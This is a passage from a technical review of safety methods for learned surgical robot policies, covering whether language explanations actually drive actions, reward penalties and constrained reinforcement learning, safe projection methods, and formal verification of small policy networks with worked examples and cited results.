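the probability of each action when someone overwrites the words with different words z′ and leaves the scene alone. If the words are faithful, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" has to produce a right turn. If the car stays in its lane, the words were only a label.

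Checking that a model's written reasoning matches its actions is easier than overwriting the reasoning, but it is a weaker test. Foutter and colleagues show that a system can produce perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its action another way. They also tested a driving model on 200 scenes before and after extra training by reinforcement learning. The training often improved the planned path even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. When they instead rewarded reasoning that fitted the scene and was consistent from step to step, the model became 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes as a leading existing model.

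In some designs, the explanation a system displays can't be the direct cause of its action. *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on surgical videos to move the camera during keyhole surgery. One network processes the image and has two separate outputs, a label for the current camera strategy and the direction of movement. Training on the labels may well improve the movements, since both outputs share most of the network. But the label doesn't feed into the movement, so the screen could show a sensible strategy while the camera did something else. The strategy groups agreed well with surgeons' own interpretation. Their purity was 0.81, meaning that about 81% of the events matched the main interpretation of their group. This is evidence that the labels make sense to surgeons, but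 it doesn't show that they explain the camera's movements.

Even when words feed into the lower network, they may have little effect. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction to name a different object within reach, without changing the scene. In simulation, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5–13%. On real robots, two of the policies went for the original object in 81% and 94% of trials.

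The new instruction had reached the networks. A simple classifier could recover the name of the requested object from their internal activity, and replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered success in every set of tasks. A developer who found the requested object represented in that activity could easily have concluded that the policy was about to pick it up.

The training data may explain why a policy ignores instructions. *APT* (2026) points out that a recorded demonstration contains hundreds of images and movements but only one sentence. The scene alone also often reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that a policy followed the instruction when nothing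 else indicated the task, but ignored it when the layout of the scene did.

Surgical recordings could easily have this flaw because operations follow a routine. For example, once the clips are in place, the next step is nearly always to cut. Kim and colleagues' training data include staged mistakes and their corrections, which makes the instructions harder to predict from the routine, but a gripper that has visibly missed the tissue also indicates what should come next. Researchers could settle the matter with a swap test, in which they stop the robot, replace "closer" with "away", and see which way the gripper moves. The result would also matter for safety, since a surgeon who corrects the robot by voice relies on its movements following the words.

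A successful swap would still leave much unexplained. "Clip the duct" may be the cause of the clipping, but the lower network determines where on the duct the clip goes, and a clip placed a few millimetres off can close the wrong vessel.

### What surgeons gain from an explanation

An explanation is useful to a surgeon supervising the robot if it helps them predict a mistake in time to prevent it. The surgical studies above did not measure this. Tagliabue and colleagues describe their plans as easy for a supervising surgeon to understand, but their experiments recorded visibility, forces and the number of actions. Ginesi and colleagues timed the planner. Shahid and colleagues call for shared benchmarks that cover surgeons' trust as well as performance and safety, but trust is a poor measure of whether surgeons can predict mistakes, because a fluent but false explanation can also increase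 it.

An experiment could directly test whether explanations help surgeons predict a robot's mistakes. Researchers would show surgeons recordings of the robot at work, pausing the recordings at random moments to ask whether the next movement will be a mistake. Some surgeons would see the explanation and others only the video. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar user study of game-playing policies, which compared saliency maps, a breakdown of the expected reward, both together, and a control condition showing only the effects of each action.

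### Whether reliability can replace explanation

Ginesi and colleagues argue that a black-box model is less acceptable in surgery because human experts can't monitor its plans. By contrast, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that well-tested accuracy should count for more than an explanation in medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it did. In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start, since explanations added to an opaque model can be wrong.

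The aspirin argument is strong when a hospital is deciding whether to use a robot. If thousands of operations on similar patients had gone well, the lack of an explanation would be a weak reason to refuse the robot, and a readable system with worse results would be a worse choice. DEFRAS has readable rules but still exceeded its force limit in most runs.

But learned surgical policies don't have a record like aspirin's, and the reasons behind a success matter more when there is little evidence. The Amidar policy played well until someone changed the score display, and ordinary tests would not have revealed this weakness. In such cases, even an unreliable tool such as a saliency map can help developers decide what to test next.

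The comparison with a drug also fails because a supervising surgeon has to decide during the operation whether to stop the robot. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't show which operation will fail, but an explanation might if it is faithful and arrives in time. A policy that moves the robot in half-millimetre increments makes too many decisions for anyone to read a reason for each. Explanations of whole surgical steps are therefore most likely to help, such as where the robot is set to grasp and which attachments its plan assumes. The surgeon can check those against the anatomy before the robot pulls.

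## Building safety limits into training

A surgeon can stop a harmful movement only if they notice it in time, so it is better if the policy rarely attempts one. Designers can discourage such movements during training by deducting reward for them, by limiting how often they happen on average, or by letting the policy choose only from safe movements. Stricter methods require designers to know more about the point at which a movement becomes harmful.

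### Penalties in the reward

Suppose a policy earns 10 points for completing an operation and loses p points for each contact with healthy tissue. Training might lead to any of these behaviours:

| Behaviour | Operations completed | Contacts per operation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 98% | 5 | 9.8 − 5p |
| Careful | 95% | 1 | 9.5 − p |
| Motionless | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If p is the penalty for each contact, fast surgery scores best when p is below 0.075, careful surgery when p is between 0.075 and 9.5, and doing nothing when p is above 9.5. A penalty of 0.07 results in five contacts per operation, while 0.08 results in one. The designers have to train a policy at each value to find the number of contacts, because they can't predict it from the penalty alone.

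Even a penalty in the range that favours careful surgery can make training fail, because training starts with a clumsy policy. If that policy completes 5% of its operations and makes 20 contacts in each, it scores 0.5 − 20p, which is negative once p exceeds 0.025. Standing still would then score better. Training changes the policy in small steps, so it may settle on standing still and never discover careful surgery. In this example, every penalty large enough to make careful surgery the best behaviour also makes standing still better than the starting policy. Designers can avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves.

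A larger penalty can lead to more violations. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with limits on how often its joints could exceed a set position, speed and torque. Their method includes a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. They tested penalty weights up to 100 times the default. The robot stayed within all the limits at up to 20 times the default but broke some of them at higher weights. They suggest that a very large penalty outweighs the rest of the update and amplifies random errors in the estimated costs. They left the other training settings unchanged, so retuning those might have helped.

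Penalties also affect only the behaviour that designers thought to penalise. For instance, the reward function for lifting fat off the kidney deducts a point for touching an organ but nothing for pulling the fat too hard.

### Limits on the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers set the number of contacts directly. They keep the reward for the task and count harm separately, as a cost:

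maximise J_r(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C is its expected total cost per episode, such as the number of tissue contacts, and d is the limit. Training algorithms can't easily handle a condition of this kind, so most of them turn it into a contest over a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to maximize L and a second, nonnegative variable, λ, to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy stays below the limit, the bracket is negative, so L is smallest when λ = 0, which leaves only the reward in L. The best policy therefore collects as much reward as possible within the limit.

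Lagrangian PPO applies this idea to the PPO algorithm. In each round, it runs a batch of episodes, measures the average cost, and updates λ with a small step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C − d))

It then changes the network's weights to favour movements with a high reward minus λ times their cost. With a limit of 5 contacts and α = 0.02, training might go like this:

| Round | Average contacts | Change in λ | New λ |
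|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 15 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 6 | +0.02 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.06 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.02 | 0.64 |

λ acts as a penalty per contact, which training adjusts until the policy meets the limit. It usually starts at or near zero, so the policy can learn the task before the penalty grows large.

The table also shows that λ adjusts too slowly. By round 4 the policy is well below the limit, but λ is still close to its peak, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious than necessary. Later λ falls too far and contacts rise again. Ding and colleagues dampen these swings by adding a term to the update based on the change in cost since the previous round. Contacts fell by nine between rounds 2 and 3, so this term would have started to lower λ before the policy overshot.

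In a test with a four-legged robot, plain PPO put joints outside the permitted position range in 8.3% of recorded steps, against a limit of 1%. Lagrangian PPO reduced this to 0.8% and also met the limits on speed and torque. Its reward was less than 0.5% below plain PPO's. P3O, which uses a fixed-weight penalty, cut position violations to 0.2% but earned about 6% less reward.

Ding and colleagues' method met every limit and earned 1.5% more reward than plain PPO. In another task, where a robot arm reached for a target, it earned almost twice as much as plain PPO. A limit can't raise the best achievable reward, because any policy that respects the limit is also available without it. Plain PPO must therefore have stopped short of the best policy, so such comparisons give only a rough idea of how much reward is lost to safety limits. Results also varied between training runs. When the researchers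 repeated the four-legged task with five random seeds, the version without the damping term broke the torque limit in several runs.

### What an average allows

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average. Suppose the limit is 5 contacts per episode. A policy that makes no contacts in 99 episodes and 400 in the hundredth averages 4, so it meets the limit. A policy that brushes the tissue six times in every episode exceeds the limit, although most surgeons would prefer that policy.

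Training may do little to correct the policy that passes. If each batch has fifty episodes, about 60% of batches contain no bad episode, and λ falls after each one. A batch with one bad episode averages 8 contacts per episode, so λ rises, but by less than it falls after a batch with none. Overall, λ stays low, so the penalty for contacts stays small.

Designers can choose a cost that better reflects rare disasters. If an episode costs 1 when it has more than 20 contacts and 0 otherwise, J_C becomes the probability of such an episode, and they can limit it to, say, 1 in 1,000. But most batches would contain no such episode, so the algorithm would have little to learn from. A yes-or-no cost also ignores severity. Ding and colleagues, for example, count the steps in which a joint exceeds its limit, so a joint moving at twice the permitted speed counts the same as one that is 1% over.

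If the limit d is set to zero, the update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged, because a count of contacts is never negative. With a policy that still touches tissue once in fifty episodes, λ keeps rising for as long as training continues, until the cost term outweighs the task reward.

These limits also apply to the finished policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) point out that constrained methods often break their limits while they are still learning. This does no harm in a simulator, but it rules these methods out for a robot that keeps learning from real tissue.

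### Limiting the worst moment

Researchers in surgical robotics have recently tried to limit the worst moment of an episode instead of the total. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) studied a set-up in which a person and a robot push the same simulated instrument and their forces add up. The instrument has to follow a straight path, get around a rigid obstacle with no preset route, and return to the path.

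At each step, the software computes a safety signal h from the instrument's clearance. The signal is zero or negative while the clearance is sufficient and positive when it is not. Training aims to keep the largest value of h in the episode at or below zero, so a single violation counts however many clean steps surround it. To balance this against the task, the researchers use the epigraph method:

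minimise z subject to max{J_safety, J_perf − z} ≤ 0

J_safety is the expected worst value of h, and J_perf is the negative of the task reward, so lower is better. The algorithm looks for the smallest z for which some policy is safe and has a J_perf no greater than z. Because z is subtracted rather than multiplied by the cost, no term has to grow without limit as the permitted number of violations approaches zero.

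Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two that use penalties. rMAPPO, a version of PPO for several controllers that learn together, was the better of the two at following the path. During training, either a second learned policy or a fixed controller played the person's part. The fixed controller pulled the instrument along the path like a spring. In the table, "near path" is the share of steps within 1 cm of the straight line, and "too close" is the share within 7.5 mm of the obstacle.

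| Test | Method | Near path | Too close | Colliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, as in training | rMAPPO | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| | Epigraph | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on the sphere, tested on a cube | rMAPPO | 30% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| | Epigraph | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hollow cone with holes | rMAPPO | 80% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| | Epigraph | 36% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Sphere, real operators | rMAPPO | 24% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
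| | Epigraph | 20% | 0.2% | 0% |

The sphere-to-cube test used policies trained with a learned partner, and the last two tests used policies trained with the fixed controller. On the sphere used in training, the penalty policy was as safe as the epigraph policy and followed the path far better, but it began to collide when the sphere was replaced with a cube. A designer who tested only on the sphere would have had no reason to prefer the more cautious epigraph policy.

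The epigraph policies kept clear of the obstacle by taking wide detours. Around the hollow cone, their typical distance from the path was 26 mm, compared with 8 mm for rMAPPO. The simulation contained only one obstacle, but in an abdomen a 26 mm detour could take the instrument into another organ. Both methods narrowly failed the hollow cone task, stopping just outside the 10 mm allowed around the goal.

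In trials with real operators, caution did not slow the epigraph policy trained with the fixed controller. It took about 9 seconds per trial, compared with about 10 for rMAPPO, and both policies succeeded every time. But only two people took part, and each completed five trials per policy. Ten trials without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of one in four. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are measurements, not guarantees. The method limits a safety value that a neural network estimates, and the obstacles were rigid.

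### Learning where the boundary is

All these methods need someone to define the harm. Low and Kumar (2025) argue in *TraCeS* that the costs and limits are often unknown or hard to specify, because the designers would have to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. They train a model on a small number of safety labels to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome. A surgeon could, for example, mark a whole recording as unsafe without saying which movement made it so.

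Other methods learn the shape of the forbidden region. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, learned constraints from experience in collision-avoidance tasks. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn From Safe Experience*, developed a method for surgical robots called safe experience reshaping, which first learns the geometry of the constraint. When the policy proposes an unsafe movement, the method replaces it with a safe one along the boundary and stores the corrected movement for the policy to train on.

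The correction is a projection onto the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the boundary at a given point. If n is an arrow of length 1 pointing straight into the forbidden region and a is the proposed movement, the corrected movement is

a′ = a − (a·n)·n

The product a·n measures how much of the movement goes into the forbidden region, and the formula removes that part. If the instrument is touching the boundary and the policy proposes to move 3 mm into a vessel and 4 mm along it, the corrected movement is 4 mm along the vessel. On a curved boundary, the correction is slightly inaccurate because the step is straight. Inside a round cavity with a radius of 10 mm, for example, a 1 mm step along the tangent ends 0.05 mm beyond the wall.

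Fan and colleagues tested safe experience reshaping on three tasks resembling real surgery, including two-dimensional cutting and three-dimensional debridement (the removal of damaged tissue). It had a lower rate of violations, completed the tasks more successfully and learned faster than the five methods they compared it with. These included reward penalties and primal-dual methods, the family to which Lagrangian PPO belongs. One likely reason is that projection replaces a bad movement with a similar one that works, whereas a penalty only marks the movement as bad.

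Some of the remaining violations may come from errors in the learned boundary. If the boundary lies 2 mm too deep, the correction starts 2 mm too late. If its direction is wrong by 10°, a movement judged safe goes 1.7 mm into the tissue over a 10 mm path, about 17% of its length. Such errors are most likely where the training data contain few contacts. The real boundary also moves whenever soft tissue is pulled aside. A network that has learned from corrected movements may still propose an unsafe one in a new situation, so safety also depends on whether the projection keeps running after training.

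Learned models of motion have the same weakness. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, use demonstrations to learn how a surgical instrument responds to commands, and warn that the model's predictions can become unreliable far from those demonstrations. They measure its prediction errors and shrink the permitted region accordingly. They also keep the instrument within a fixed distance of positions and orientations from the demonstrations, so the robot can't enter a safe area that no demonstrator visited.

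### Boundaries known in advance

If engineers can write the constraint as a formula, the policy doesn't have to learn it from mistakes. Liu and colleagues use such a formula in ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". It restricts the policy to proposing safe movements, whereas safe experience reshaping corrects a movement after the policy has proposed it.

The engineers write each constraint as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ, which is never negative and measures the remaining room:

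k(s) + μ = 0

The constraint manifold is the set of combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation. For example, if the instrument has to stay at least 2 mm from a vessel and x is its distance in millimetres, then k = 2 − x and μ = x − 2, so at a distance of 6 mm there are 4 mm to spare. The policy's output specifies a direction along the manifold, and the software converts that direction into a command for the robot.

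The slack has its own equation of motion, which prevents it from falling below zero. If the equation allowed an approach speed of 1 mm/s per millimetre of slack, a full-speed command towards the vessel would move the instrument at 4 mm/s with 4 mm of slack, at 1 mm/s with 1 mm, and not at all at the boundary. Even random movements are then safe, so the robot can learn on real hardware from the first attempt. Liu and colleagues let a robot arm continue training while it played air hockey on a real table.

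Their safety proof assumes that the engineers know the constraints and how the robot responds to commands. If disturbances affect the robot's motion, it may violate the constraints, but the proof still limits the size of the violations. The constraints must also be smooth. Liu and colleagues suggest using a neural network to approximate any that are not, but the guarantee would then apply to the approximation, which can have the same errors as any learned boundary.

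In surgery, engineers know the robot's joint limits and the point where the instrument enters the body, and a scan can show the position of bone. They rarely have an accurate formula for the position of a vessel that moves with every breath. They can add a safety margin, but a robot that has to stay 2 mm from a vessel can't remove a tumour 1 mm away from it. Slowing the robot near the boundary also makes dissection along a vessel take longer.

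These drawbacks come from restricting the robot's movements. According to Robohub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications*, which presents ATACOM, methods that build constraints into the learning process often learn more slowly. Fan and colleagues' faster learning is an exception. Surgeons already work with similar boundaries, called virtual fixtures, which restrict an instrument whether a person or a policy controls it.

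### Penalising mistakes before they happen

An ordinary cost applies only to states that the policy has visited, so the policy learns nothing directly from a collision at one position about a position 1 mm away. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) address this by checking a whole region of states during training.

The check uses safety properties, rules that forbid an action across a range of inputs. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a forerunner from 2023, describes the procedure. The algorithm draws random points from a region of inputs around an unsafe state, feeds each one to the network, and counts how often the network chooses the forbidden action. If the network chooses it for 80 of 1,000 points, the violation value is 8%. The algorithm uses this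 value as a penalty, so the policy loses reward for mistakes it would make in states it has never visited.

The researchers use random points because an exact calculation takes too long. Formal verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and training would need to repeat the calculation many times. A sample of 1,000 points takes little time, and its margin of error can be calculated. If the sample gives 8%, the true share is probably between 6% and 10%.

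Marzari and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks and on robots that navigate real environments, but not on surgical tasks. Their policies entered fewer unsafe states and performed better than those trained with existing methods. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) had already reported that such a penalty greatly reduced unsafe behaviour and preserved good returns. These results suggest that the added safety came with little or no loss of performance, but the violation value is still a penalty, so a large enough reward could outweigh it.

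Random points can also miss a small pocket of dangerous inputs. The colonoscopy policies, for instance, receive sixteen brightness values. A pocket that spans half the permitted range of each value fills only 1/65,536 of the region, so 1,000 random points would miss it about 98% of the time.

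## Formal verification of trained policies

Formal verification checks whole ranges of inputs to a trained network instead of sampling points from them, so it can't miss a small unsafe region within a range. If the computation finishes in time, it produces either a proof that the network obeys a safety property everywhere in the range or an input for which the network violates it. Researchers at the University of Verona have tried this on two simulated surgical tasks, lifting fat off a kidney and steering a camera capsule through a colon.

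### Writing a safety property

A safety property combines a range for every input with a requirement on the output. For a motor controller, the requirement might be that the commanded speed stays below a limit. A policy that chooses the movement with the highest score needs a different requirement, because only the order of the scores matters. Pore and colleagues write their properties for tissue retraction in this form:

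if x₁ is in [a₁, b₁] and … and x₈ is in [a₈, b₈], then yⱼ > yᵢ

Here x₁ to x₈ are the eight inputs, each with a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The score of the forbidden movement is yᵢ, and the score of another movement is yⱼ. If the property holds, the forbidden movement never has the highest score when the inputs are within those limits.

The policy also has to always choose the movement with the highest score. During training, PPO picks movements partly at random to explore, so it would still often pick a forbidden movement with the second-highest score. The proof is therefore useful in an operation only if engineers switch this randomness off.

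### Pushing intervals through a network

No computer can test every point in a continuous range, so many verifiers calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. For example, a unit might compute 2a − b and replace a negative total with zero. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the total lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has an interval for the score of each movement.

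The computed interval always contains the true score, but it can be far too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and gives −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. In one network that Corsi and colleagues examined in 2020, the output varied by about 0.009 over the whole input range, but a leading interval tool of the time computed an interval 11 wide.

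Even perfectly accurate intervals may not settle which of two scores is higher. Let a network have one input x between 0 and 1 and two scores, y₀ = x + 0.3 and y₁ = x. The score y₀ is always higher. But over the full range, y₀ runs from 0.3 to 1.3 and y₁ from 0 to 1. These intervals overlap, so they prove nothing. The verifier therefore splits the input range and checks each piece separately:

| Range of x | y₀ | y₁ | Lowest y₀ above highest y₁? |
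|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0 to 1 | No |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.8 to 1.05 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.05 to 1.3 | 0.75 to 1 | Yes |

The four quarters cover the whole range, so y₀ > y₁ holds everywhere. The pieces have to be narrower than 0.3, the amount by which y₀ exceeds y₁, so halves would have been too wide. If y₀ exceeded y₁ by only 0.01, the verifier would need more than a hundred pieces.

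In a real network, some pieces may be unsafe throughout, because the forbidden movement's lowest score is above the highest score of every other movement. If a piece is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, the verifier splits it again, down to a minimum size the engineers choose.

Splitting takes a lot of computation when a network has many inputs. Cutting every input range into quarters gives 65,536 pieces for eight inputs and about 4.3 billion for sixteen. A verifier can reduce the work by splitting only the undecided pieces and choosing carefully which input to split next. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) found in a small test with two inputs that always splitting the widest range saved over 90% of the memory needed in the worst case. However, worst-case computing time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

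Some verifiers reduce the need for splitting by carrying formulas through the network as well as intervals. In the example, subtracting the formula for y₁ from the formula for y₀ gives exactly 0.3, which proves the property without splitting. This is harder when a unit outputs zero in one part of the range and a positive number in another, because no single straight line describes its output. The verifier can then enclose the output between two parallel lines. For example, if the total z lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between z/2 and (z + 1)/2. Errors grow more slowly because these bounds still depend on the input.

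### The violation rate

A single counterexample shows that a property fails, but not whether it fails almost everywhere or only in one corner of the range. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to verifiers that only answer yes or no. The violation rate addresses it by measuring the unsafe share of the input range:

violation rate = volume of the unsafe pieces ÷ volume of the whole range

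If y₁ in the example were 2x instead of x, it would exceed y₀ whenever x was above 0.3. A rule that y₀ must be higher would then have a violation rate of 70%.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes an exact way to compute this rate. The algorithm splits the input region until each piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the sizes of the unsafe pieces. Corsi and colleagues' 2020 method is faster because it estimates the range of each score from a few sample points in a piece. With 20 points, it estimated the width of the output mentioned above as 0.006 instead of 0.009. An interval that is too narrow can cause the method to miss an unsafe input, so its result is an estimate rather than a proof.

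### Lifting fat off a simulated kidney

Pore and colleagues used formal interval bounds to check their retraction policies. They wrote eleven properties requiring the instrument to stay within a permitted region, five for the approach to the tumour and six for the lift. The approach has one fewer because there is no obstacle in one direction. They then compared two policies, one trained with a penalty for collisions and for leaving the region, and one trained without it.

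| Limit of the permitted region | Violation rate with penalties | Without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (facing the spine) | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach, upper z | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Lift, lower x | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| Lift, upper x | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Lift, lower y | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| The four other limits | 0.0% | 0.0% |
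| Mean of all eleven | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalties clearly helped. Nine of the eleven properties have a violation rate of 0.0%, and where that figure is exact and not rounded, it proves that the property holds throughout the range checked. But the mean violation rate gives every property the same weight, and the worst result is for the spine, where a collision could do serious damage. In almost a quarter of the range checked for that property, the penalised policy still selects a movement in the wrong direction. Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the properties by the harm a violation could cause.

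Pore and colleagues attribute the high violation rate near the spine to the complex shape of the obstacle. However, another of their policies, trained with penalties for only three of the limits, had a violation rate of 0.0% there. That policy broke the rule for the upper z limit in 100% of the range. They suspect that policies compensate, becoming safer in one direction and less safe in another. They also state that the policies trained on some of the limits never broke those limits, but their results include two exceptions, with rates of 14.3% and 1.6%.

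The violation rate also depended on how long the policy was trained. Halfway through training, the policy with safety penalties had a mean violation rate of 39.31%, higher than that of the finished policy without them.

The penalties barely reduced performance. Pore and colleagues started each policy from 25 positions and measured how much of the tumour was visible to a camera afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.41 with penalties and 0.42 without. Both are poor results for a manoeuvre meant to expose the tumour. Grasping the fat near its attachment exposed none of the tumour. Visibility is not part of the reward or any of the eleven properties.

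### Why the violation rate does not limit the risk

The violation rate is the share of the input range where the policy violates the safety properties. Pore and colleagues call it "an upper bound of the probability to violate the safety properties", but that probability depends on which inputs the robot receives during an operation. A surgeon therefore cannot read 3.07% as a worst case.

In the example with a 70% violation rate, a robot whose input always stayed below 0.3 would never break the rule, while one whose input always stayed above 0.3 would break it at every step. The second robot's probability of a violation would be 100%, which is above the supposed upper bound.

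For the retraction policy, the evidence suggests a lower risk. Pore and colleagues recorded the inputs during 1,000 simulated episodes and found that the policy rarely reached the unsafe part of the range. Most violations occurred where the tip's y coordinate was low and the distance to the target was large, a combination that seldom came up. This is reassuring, but the result comes from testing only those episodes and could change with a different starting position or a disturbance such as a slipping gripper.

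The rate is even harder to interpret because the position inputs already determine one of the eight inputs, the distance between tip and target. The range therefore contains impossible combinations, such as a tip right beside its target with a reported distance of several centimetres. The possible combinations form a surface with no volume, so a violation rate of 0.001% could in principle include every input the robot will ever receive, and only a rate of exactly zero rules out violations for all of them.

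The Verona researchers have described the rate inconsistently. In 2020, Corsi and colleagues wrote that it does not measure the true probability of a violation, because some inputs are more likely than others. Corsi's 2023 thesis again calls it an upper bound, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* states that it can be read as a probability. Even a true probability of 3% per step would be high for surgery, since it would give about a 70% chance of at least one violation over forty independent steps.

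The violation rate is still useful for comparing networks. Corsi tested six networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. All six had earned the maximum reward, so reward alone could not distinguish them, but they broke two simple rules against turning towards a nearby aircraft to very different extents. Across the networks, as the violation rate fell from about 50% to 5%, the estimated collision rate in a set of dangerous situations fell from 14.2% to 0.7%.

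Corsi proposes storing the unsafe pieces in a list and checking the robot's current input against it before every movement. For an industrial arm, searching the list took less than 0.01 seconds when the violation rate was low, which was fast enough to keep up with the arm. At a violation rate of about 12%, it took 1.02 seconds. On similar hardware, the list for the spine would probably be too long to search between half-millimetre steps.

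### Choosing among 300 colonoscopy policies

In the colonoscopy study of 2023, Corsi and colleagues used verification to select a policy. From its sixteen brightness values, the network chooses whether to steer the capsule up, down, left or right, or to keep its direction. Four properties forbid steering towards a very bright area, where the wall is probably close. The one for the upper wall is:

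if the four squares in the top row are between 0.8 and 1, and the other twelve are between 0 and 0.6, then the policy does not steer up

The researchers checked the best 300 policies trained with standard PPO and the best 300 trained with Lagrangian PPO, which limited the average number of steps in contact with the wall to 500 per episode. The table gives the number of policies for which the verifier found at least one violation.

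| Property | Standard PPO, policies that break it | Lagrangian PPO, policies that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper wall | 300 | 221 |
| Lower wall | 246 | 198 |
| Left wall | 80 | 53 |
| Right wall | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that obey all four | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of all four simulated colons every time, so success rates did not reveal these differences. Passing did not require slow or overly cautious movement. One of the three policies that passed took paths 81% to 92% as long as each colon's centreline, compared with 86% to 99% for standard PPO.

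The limit on wall contact made violations less common but did not eliminate them. If the four properties were independent, about ten of the 300 constrained policies should have passed all four, but only three did. The shortfall may be due to the compensation that Pore and colleagues suspected, in which a policy that is safe in one direction tends to be less safe in another.

A proof, unlike a good test record, is just as valid for a policy picked from 300 as for the only one trained. But it doesn't cover dangers outside the four properties.

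Changing the brightness of one square by 0.18 reversed one standard PPO policy's decision. The square was the sixth of sixteen, in the second row, so the bright top row that signalled danger was the same in both images. The policy steered towards the wall in only one of them, and a test using the other image would not have revealed the problem.

### What the proofs leave out

Each of the four colonoscopy properties forbids one steering direction in one kind of situation, but none requires the capsule to avoid the wall. A policy that never changed the capsule's direction would satisfy all four and still run into the wall at the first bend. The researchers left the right response open so that the policy could find its own strategy, which is reasonable during training but weakens the proof.

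The properties also cover only single decisions, although a collision usually results from many. At the published speeds, the capsule moves forward 3 mm per second and turns about 1° per second, so it travels about 30 mm while turning 10°. It may therefore have to start turning long before the wall looks bright. To prove that the capsule never hits the wall, engineers would have to follow the policy's decisions over time and predict how the capsule and the colon respond to each one. They can do this for systems whose motion they can describe with equations, but they rarely have accurate equations for soft tissue.

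Brightness is also only a proxy for distance. A wet fold may reflect strongly from far away, while dark fluid could hide a wall almost touching the lens. The proof would still be correct about the network's inputs, but the capsule could be heading into tissue. Corsi and colleagues plan to test different lighting, fluids and polyps, none of which their simulation included.

The chosen ranges leave gaps as well. If the squares in the top row have a brightness of 0.7, no property applies, because 0.7 is above the safe range and below the bright one. No property covers an image with a bright top row and a bright left column either, because each requires all the squares outside its own row or column to be dark. A capsule wedged into a corner could produce such an image. Engineers could add properties for these cases once they identify them.

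Even a long list of properties can miss unsafe behaviour. One of the aircraft networks in Corsi's thesis satisfied all fifteen properties normally used to test such networks, yet its estimated collision rate was still 0.56%. In the retraction study, the properties cover contact with hard structures such as the ribs and spine. By design, they exclude contact with soft tissue near the tumour, and they don't limit how hard the robot pulls on the fat.

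Finally, both surgical networks have very few inputs. Corsi and colleagues reduced each camera image to sixteen numbers, partly to make verification manageable. A policy that used the full image could draw on more information, but engineers would struggle to write a property for it. "There is a vessel on the left" corresponds to countless combinations of pixel values, and no simple set of ranges contains exactly those combinations.

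### How large a network can be

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked thirteen tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code.

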